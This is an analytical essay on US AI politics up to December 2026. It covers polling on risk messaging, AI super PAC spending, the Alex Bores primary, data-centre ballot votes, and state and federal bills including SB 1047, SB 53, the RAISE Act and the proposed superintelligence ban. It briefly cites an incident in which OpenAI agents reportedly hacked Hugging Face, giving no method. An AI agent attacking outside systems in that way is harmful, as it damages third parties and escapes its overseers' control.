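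Polls give conflicting evidence on whether the warnings were working before 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60 percent. A post on an effective altruism forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that Seismic found a drop from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both cite Seismic, so the figures probably come from different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same general question each year since 2021. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was again 52 percent in June 2026. Neither the warnings nor the campaigns about jobs moved that share much after 2023.

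Trippenbach and colleagues' advice goes further than their evidence. They want campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then use the public's anger to win measures such as safety tests, independent audits and company liability, which would also help against catastrophes. Their model is the environmental movement, which combined worries about air, wildlife and energy into one cause. They acknowledge that this may not happen and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Yet they also say campaigners must begin with harms people already feel if they are to succeed, which a ranking of messages can't show. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary for a wider audience, leaves out the doubts and concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

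In their own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for this plan, because a message can test well and still lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative.

#### A warning and an incident

The most useful newer research concerns who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to a script about AI risks in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

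The researchers then replaced the executives with the story of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. A catastrophe that had sounded like conjecture in July seemed plausible in August. Even in July, people had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

This fits the idea that people discount warnings from those with an interest in them but pay attention to events that anyone can check. The evidence is weak because focus groups are small and the August script differed in other ways. For instance, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. If the finding holds up, it is bad for the executives' credibility but fairly good for safety advocates, who can describe the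 incident without quoting an executive.

The Hugging Face attack also complicates the claim that extinction messages do not work. Trippenbach and colleagues tested them nine months before the attack became widely known, when campaigners had no comparable example to offer. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had already shown that headlines about extinction could make people think AI was more dangerous, though changing people's opinions is much easier than getting them to act politically.

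#### Attacks on the elite

Toscano and Stone came closest to testing an anti-elite message, in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. They showed voters statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. In one, the Republican senator Josh Hawley says that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is installing "a rich and powerful elite".

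| Speaker | Statement in brief | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through science | 38% |
| David Sacks | Remove red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and building it is a moral duty | 32% |

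Hawley did better than the three men who speak for the industry, but fewer than half of voters agreed with him. The pope's statement is so mild that it is hard to see why anyone would reject it. Hawley's combines claims about workers, the rich and American ideals, so it is unclear which of them people liked. None of the five statements is about extinction.

None of these studies directly compared messages about extinction, job losses and billionaires. Such a comparison would give similar people one of the three, all equally well written, and count who then donated or wrote to Congress. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a survey experiment run in June 2026, randomly assigned people to different videos and different information about capital, then measured their support for AI regulation and for taxing wealth. Its registration describes the design but not the results. For now, there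 is decent evidence that jobs and children are better opening subjects than extinction, but very little on whether mentioning billionaires helps.

### Three political groups and their money

Three groups of super PACs tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections over AI. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave at least $25 million together with his wife.

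Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit does not spend the money on elections. This keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's other work, donors who want to help candidates can give everything to the super PACs.

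Guardrails Alliance is much smaller and attacks both companies' owners and their money. Wimbish, a staff writer at the American Prospect, lists its funders as the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, the progressive groups Movement Voter Project and UltraViolet Action, and individual donors, including tech workers. On its website, the group says a few "unaccountable billionaires" should not control AI, and describes a coalition of worried union members, parents, progressives and AI safety researchers.

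OpenAI denies any corporate connection with Leading the Future and says that Brockman donates in a personal capacity. Garrison Lovely doubts that this separation means much. In his newsletter, Obsolete, he cites press reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, and a Washington policy strategist who says that congressional staff treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's. Lehane says he is not involved in its daily operations. OpenAI's denial may be accurate about its finances but misleading about whose interests the group serves.

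Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, also paid for less visible persuasion. Lovely describes a Wired report by Taylor Lorenz, which found that a marketing agency was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, later connected the organisation to two X accounts, one that mocked "doomers" and another that posed as a doomer and used violent language. David Sacks had accused rich donors of manufacturing fear of AI. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the industry's side was also manufacturing fear, by posing as a violent opponent.

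### The Alex Bores primary

By Sledge's count, the two large networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running to succeed Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat, in New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. He worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and left over its work for Trump's immigration policies. He then co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which made him Leading the Future's main target.

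Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. These add up to about $23 million, so Stan and Sledge must have counted slightly differently. Shortly before the vote, Wimbish reported that Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had alone spent $3.5 million supporting Bores. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000.

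The adverts against Bores contained little about whether governments should regulate AI. His campaign complained that Leading the Future had accused him of secretly working for the AI industry and had sent Manhattan voters glossy leaflets full of quarrels and jargon from technology Twitter. The adverts also attacked him for having worked at Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders was helping to fund them. This account comes from his campaign, which was not neutral. But the strategy makes sense, because Democratic primary voters in Manhattan are more likely to be swayed by accusations of ties to AI companies than by a defence of those companies.

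The other side used the same hostility more openly. In its adverts, Guardrails Alliance told voters that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions to buy the seat, and urged them to send a message. Adam Green, a board member of its sister organisation, told Wimbish that the group could not match the industry's spending, so it aimed to turn that spending "from an asset to a liability". He cited Elon Musk, whose $30 million in a Wisconsin court election, he said, drove people to vote against Musk's candidate. Green also said that Anthropic lacked "clean hands" for this argument. Voters who disliked AI billionaires could see that some of them were backing Bores.

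On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. Leading the Future had set out to keep Bores out of Congress, so its supporters could call the result a success. But more of the AI money had backed Bores than opposed him, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting his views on AI. Bores was also not the favourite, with prediction markets giving him about a 41 percent chance. One election can't show whether he would have won without the adverts or lost by more.

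The primary may have had more effect on other politicians than on the voters of Manhattan. A state legislator who believes that writing an AI law will bring $8 million of attack adverts may decide to write a law about something else. Green's side hoped politicians would instead learn that opposing the industry attracts rich allies and free publicity. After June, politicians could draw either lesson, because Bores had received more money than most first-time candidates for Congress and still lost.

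### The November results

After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". That same month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

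Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, classes a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or as leaning to one side (White 2026, *Election results*). She found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which the AI groups modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Its overall success rate was 91 percent, but it won only 56 percent of the competitive races, where money might have mattered.

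White estimates that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the elections, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Crypto groups spent about two-thirds of the total, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, so her conclusion is mainly about crypto. The AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

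Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

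That gives Public First too much credit. Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A good year for Democrats explains both groups' defeats more simply. It would also explain why a Democrat could win in South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans, though the nickname may have helped a little.

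Super PACs choose whom to support partly by who they think will win, so a group's record reflects its forecasts as well as its influence. Their adverts were often about other subjects, as in the Bores race, so voters could respond to them without learning anything about AI. AI was a top issue for only 6 percent of voters in early summer. That is enough to decide a close race if they all vote the same way, but neither party had won them over. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent thought neither party would do a good job.

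Toscano and Stone ran an experiment to try to isolate the effect of a candidate's position on AI. They told each respondent that a local candidate, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, held one of three positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting liability for AI companies for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt candidates in all six states the researchers studied closely, five of which usually vote Republican, although Trump voters nationally were about neutral. As Toscano and Stone acknowledge, people are bad at predicting their own votes. An experiment that mentions only AI also makes the issue seem more important than it would in a real campaign. The experiment is still better evidence than the November results that opposing AI regulation hurts candidates, because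 it randomly assigned the position each respondent heard about.

### Votes on data centres

Voters had a direct say on AI through ballot measures on data centres, and on 3 November they sided against data centres in 40 of 41. Polls had suggested that opposition was common but not overwhelming. In the Annenberg survey that spring, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. The gap is partly explained by where the votes were held. People collect signatures for a ballot measure where a company wants to build and the neighbours are already angry, so the places that voted are not a fair sample of the country.

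Local campaigns against data centres have drawn larger crowds than the AI safety movement has. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the largest AI safety protest with data-centre town halls that had to move outdoors because so many people came. Guardrails Alliance cites a count of at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025.

Votes against data centres are the clearest political defeats the AI industry has suffered, but they are weak evidence for any particular view of what is wrong with AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents mentioned utility bills, water use and air pollution. A resident could vote against a data centre for those reasons while using a chatbot every day, and might have voted the same way on a chemical plant. Others may have wanted to hurt the billionaires, protect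 their jobs or slow the race to superintelligence, and the results don't show how many voters had each motive.

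## Effects on bills and laws

Voters can reject a data centre for any reason, but lawmakers who want to regulate AI have to choose a remedy, which ought to depend on what they think is wrong. Someone who fears that companies will lose control of their models would require them to publish their precautions and report accidents, or would ban the most dangerous models. Someone who thinks owners are using AI against workers would protect people at work or tax the owners. A politician who blames a few billionaires would take decisions about AI away from them, perhaps by halting their data centres. If rich donors manufactured the alarm, as David Sacks says, the obvious remedy is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, because it stops states from regulating in response to that alarm.

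In practice the match is loose. The table lists seven proposals in rough chronological order.

| Proposal | Supporters' main argument | Remedy | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | AI could cause a catastrophe | Safety plans, audits, shutdown and liability | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Ban on state AI laws, US Congress | Fifty sets of rules would hold companies back | Preemption | Removed by the Senate in 2025 |
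| SB 53, California | AI could cause a catastrophe | Transparency and incident reports | Law since 2025 |
| SB 7, California | Employers let software discipline and fire people | Human review and notice to workers | Vetoed in 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | AI could cause a catastrophe | Transparency and incident reports | Signed in 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| Data-centre moratorium, US Congress | Billionaires, job losses and catastrophe | No new AI data centres | Not passed |
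| Superintelligence ban, US Congress | Oligarchs are building AI that nobody can control | A permanent ban and a pause | Not passed |

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Although the bill is the best-known product of the worry about catastrophe, it also addressed concentrated ownership through plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

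The coalition behind the bill was also mixed. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Service Employees International Union supported it. Marc Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Some investors blamed effective altruists for the bill, but opponents mainly argued that it would hurt start-ups and open-source software, and that Congress should make the rules.

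Before the final votes in August, Wiener dropped plans for a new state agency to oversee the largest models and cut much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. For example, a small model that decides who gets medical care might do more harm than a large one that writes adverts.

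Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 is close to what critics of extinction warnings say, but it can't fully explain the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also ignores how the model is used. The more important difference is that SB 53 lacks SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and general duty of care. This gives some support to Garrison Lovely's view that industry pressure caused the veto.

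### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and still beat China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions and Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter version but abandoned it, saying the measure could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate removed the provision from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

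The measure's opponents talked about children, musicians' voices and states' rights, and hardly at all about extinction. They treated the technology companies as a common enemy, and their campaign is the best example of an anti-corporate message winning a vote in Congress. But the margin exaggerates how many senators the message persuaded, because Ted Cruz, the measure's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he had lost.

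### Three bills on two governors' desks

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener based the new bill on their report. The bill kept the CalCompute plan but relied mostly on disclosure, and it exempted nearly all start-ups.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. She told the podcast interviewer Qureshi in May 2026 that the real achievement is that large states are learning to regulate AI and could act quickly if Congress does not. She gave less credit to the requirement to publish safety plans, because many companies were already writing them voluntarily. She also thinks each law makes the next one easier to pass. Illinois is a good example, since it adopted the outside audits that California had dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by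 the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that these audits begin in 2028. Growing public alarm could also explain Illinois's decision, so it is only modest evidence that one state's law leads to another's.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which the California Labor Federation sponsored and supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have required employers to tell workers when they used software to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Newsom shared the supporters' concern but objected that the notice requirements would also cover harmless tools, and pointed to new privacy regulations on the same technology.

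A simple explanation for the different outcomes of SB 53 and SB 7 is that the bills affected very different numbers of businesses, though the outcomes also seem to fit the complaint that politicians take distant catastrophes more seriously than workers. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large AI developers. SB 7 would have applied to any employer with scheduling or performance software, and the state's Chamber of Commerce led a long list of business groups against it. In 2024 Newsom had signed two narrower labour bills, which protect performers from unauthorised digital copies of themselves and mainly affected film studios and other media companies.

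New York's RAISE Act started out stronger than SB 53. Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to replace most of the text with something much closer to SB 53. The replacement drops the restriction on release and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. New York kept one stricter rule. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article from The Paypers, explains that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most of them.

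### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced his data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led the effort in the House. It is the clearest case of the two worries in one bill. To show how dangerous AI is, Sanders lists ten people and what they have said or done, and gives the fortunes of five of them. The list includes Musk, "worth $826,600,000,000", for predicting the end of all jobs and comparing AI to "summoning the demon", and Geoffrey Hinton for estimating a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Sanders then quotes Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis again, along with Sam Altman, as people who have favoured regulation or a slower pace, so he both blames the industry's leaders and relies on them as experts.

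The bill would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws requiring the government to approve AI products before their release, preventing AI from displacing workers, and sharing the companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise anyone's electricity bill or worsen climate change, created union jobs, and had the consent of the communities they affected. Even then, the moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it. The bill would also stop exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at present probably means nearly every country.

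The moratorium on new data centres addresses local harm much better than it addresses the risk of extinction. A company could still train a dangerous model in existing data centres, although with less computing power than it wanted. Once the moratorium's conditions were met, a superintelligence could run in a data centre with good labour standards, provided that the government had approved it. The moratorium might still slow the whole industry, which Sanders says he wants.

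The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders talked about "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" and the future of humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Ro Khanna, a progressive who represents Silicon Valley, also warned of "oligarchic capture" when he appeared with Sanders at Stanford, but he did not want a moratorium, Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’*. He preferred to steer the growth of data centres towards renewable energy and efficient use of water.

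Congress has not passed Sanders's bill to block data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) described it as a marker for the populist left, which is probably fair. Proposals to block data centers have done far better as local ballot measures, where voters could stop one data center without deciding who should own AI.

### The superintelligence ban

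The ban that Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 almost reverses this combination. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they promised to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". But their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention jobs, taxes or ownership. The ban, the pause and the treaties are all remedies for extinction risk, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty". Sanders had put his ownership plan in a separate bill in June, which would use a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public wealth fund.

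The sponsors also cited the companies' own promises, noting in their announcement that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. SB 53 also built on voluntary policies, but it requires companies to publish and follow whatever policies they choose, whereas Sanders and Casar would make them stop development.

Although the bill was aimed at AI oligarchs, current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Gary Marcus, who distrusts the companies and has asked the Senate for an AI agency, opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He was open to a temporary pause,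 even one of several years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

The bill's drafting is a more serious problem. The ban covers any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, and the first trait listed is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves had said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and would dislike almost any version of the ban, but this objection is about the bill's text and seems right. Its other complaint, that the bill punishes what a system could do before it has done any harm, is weaker because no one could enforce a penalty after human extinction.

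Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. A bill that narrow might leave out the new department and the wider pause. The sponsors would then be doing what Wiener and Bores did, which was to start with a strong bill and then look for a version that could pass.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

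No federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried again to pass one in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Six months later, states were "increasingly" regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

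Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws. No court has settled the question.

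Pressure from Washington may still have affected Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination when companies use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on notifying the people affected. However, Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up changes that were coming anyway.

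The strongest effort in Congress is a 269-page draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while putting new duties on the largest developers (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

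In July the two introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would bar states from putting new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and apply their ordinary laws. A law like SB 7, which regulates employers, would probably survive, but laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be at risk. The bill's sponsors want to replace state laws about catastrophe with a national one, so support for preemption does not always come from disbelief in the danger.

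On 19 November Trahan proposed a further concession called floor preemption. If Congress required companies to report incidents within seven days, ordinary preemption would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one. Floor preemption would replace only California's, because New York's is shorter. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective when one has a shorter deadline and another covers more kinds of incident.

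The bill has not become law. It will expire when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers. They are less likely than Republicans to pass a broad ban on state laws, but Trump can still veto anything they pass, so the state laws stand for now.

### Whether extinction warnings lead to light rules

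Critics such as Kayser-Bril expect talk of extinction to lead to rules that AI companies can accept. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit this prediction well. SB 1047 and the Sanders and Casar ban do not, although their supporters also warned of extinction.

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, which included 20-year prison sentences, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, though Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary. Both pairs of politicians were worried about AI that escapes control, so that worry is a poor explanation for why a particular law is light.

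Bills about workers have also been weakened or failed. Newsom vetoed SB 7, and Colorado replaced its discrimination law with a weaker one. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Although one of its sponsors says AI is putting a rich elite in power, the bill is a transparency rule, as light as anything in SB 53.

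The rules that survive are generally light ones, whatever their supporters fear. Sponsors remove what businesses most dislike, and governors who want to keep technology companies in their state veto much of the rest. This generalisation is based on only a few bills, mostly from California and New York, and Illinois's audits are a partial exception.

### Whether attacking the companies widens coalitions

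The 99 to 1 vote is the best evidence that it does. Revanur describes the campaign against preemption as an alliance of family-first conservatives, mothers who had lost their children to addictive AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors. She helped build the alliance and so has reason to present it favourably, but the range of people who took part is not in doubt.

It was an alliance to block something. People can agree to stop a bill without agreeing on anything else, but to pass a new law they have to agree on a remedy. The proposals that attack billionaires most directly have found fewer partners in Congress. Sanders introduced the moratorium in the Senate with no co-sponsors, and the ban's two lead sponsors are both on the left. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors present in the language of risk management, had three Republicans and three Democrats behind it from the start.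 That is still a small coalition, but it is more evenly split between the parties than any Sanders has assembled.

SB 1047 attracted unions, actors and Musk by warning of catastrophe, with little hostility toward the companies. Hawley's earlier bill to test advanced AI, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists public safety, civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" together as things AI puts at risk. A bill may attract a wide coalition when several groups each find their own worry in it, and naming a villain may help mainly when the aim is to stop a bill.

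### Whether accusations about motives cause delay

There is little sign of this in the dates. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In August 2025, the month before the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as part of its legal fight with Musk. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics, which Encode denied. Revanur says Encode got more attention than ever before when the subpoena became public.

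SB 1047 supports the claim better, since some opponents did portray it as a project of effective altruists. But the legislature passed it within seven months, and in his veto message Newsom objected to the bill's design. New York's six-month wait between the vote and the signature is weak evidence, because governors there often leave contentious bills until December. Suspicion has most clearly helped to stop preemption legislation, and in that case people were suspicious of the technology companies.

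Accusations could do harm that these histories would not show. A legislator who expects opponents to call her a tool of billionaire doomers may never write a bill, and a staff member may reject a good proposal because of who paid for it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to interview the people who decided against acting.

### Incidents, lobbying and party control

Incidents seem to explain the timing of political action better than framing does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when he announced his proposed ban. After the alarm of September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, two years after he vetoed a bill that required audits. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan the following week. Both governors are possible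 presidential candidates, so they had other reasons to look serious about AI. Incidents also don't determine which remedy politicians choose, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed before any comparable incident.

Lobbying best explains what sponsors gave up. Revanur argues that political money works when the public already agrees or isn't paying attention, which is why she thinks it worked for the cryptocurrency industry and is failing for AI. If she is right, the AI industry should do badly in prominent public fights and well on details that few voters follow. That is roughly what happened. The industry lost the Senate vote on preemption, but negotiators dropped the RAISE Act's restriction on release in talks that hardly anyone outside politics noticed.

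Party control only partly explains these outcomes. Democratic governors signed all the state laws on catastrophic risk discussed here, but a Democrat also vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7. In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. They could have passed the ban on state laws without Democratic votes if they had agreed among themselves.

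### Europe

The European Union's AI Act combines remedies that American campaigners often treat as competing. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before most politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on risky ones, such as hiring. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

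In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding EU rules for foundation models, partly to protect the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha. They argued from national industrial interests, and accusations about billionaires or doomers played a much smaller part. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which cover most of the present harms. The proposal gives some support to critics who say such harms get the lowest priority, although businesses had asked for the delay because the technical standards were late.

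Europe has gone further than California on work. A 2024 directive on platform workers, such as delivery riders and drivers, requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker or close their account. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers far fewer employers than SB 7 would have, which may be part of why it passed, but unions also have a formal role in making EU employment law that American unions lack.

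Britain has been slower to legislate. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. The biggest parliamentary fight over AI that year was about copyright. Musicians and writers wanted companies to disclose which works they had used for training, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to require it. The government refused, and the final law only required ministers to report on the subject.
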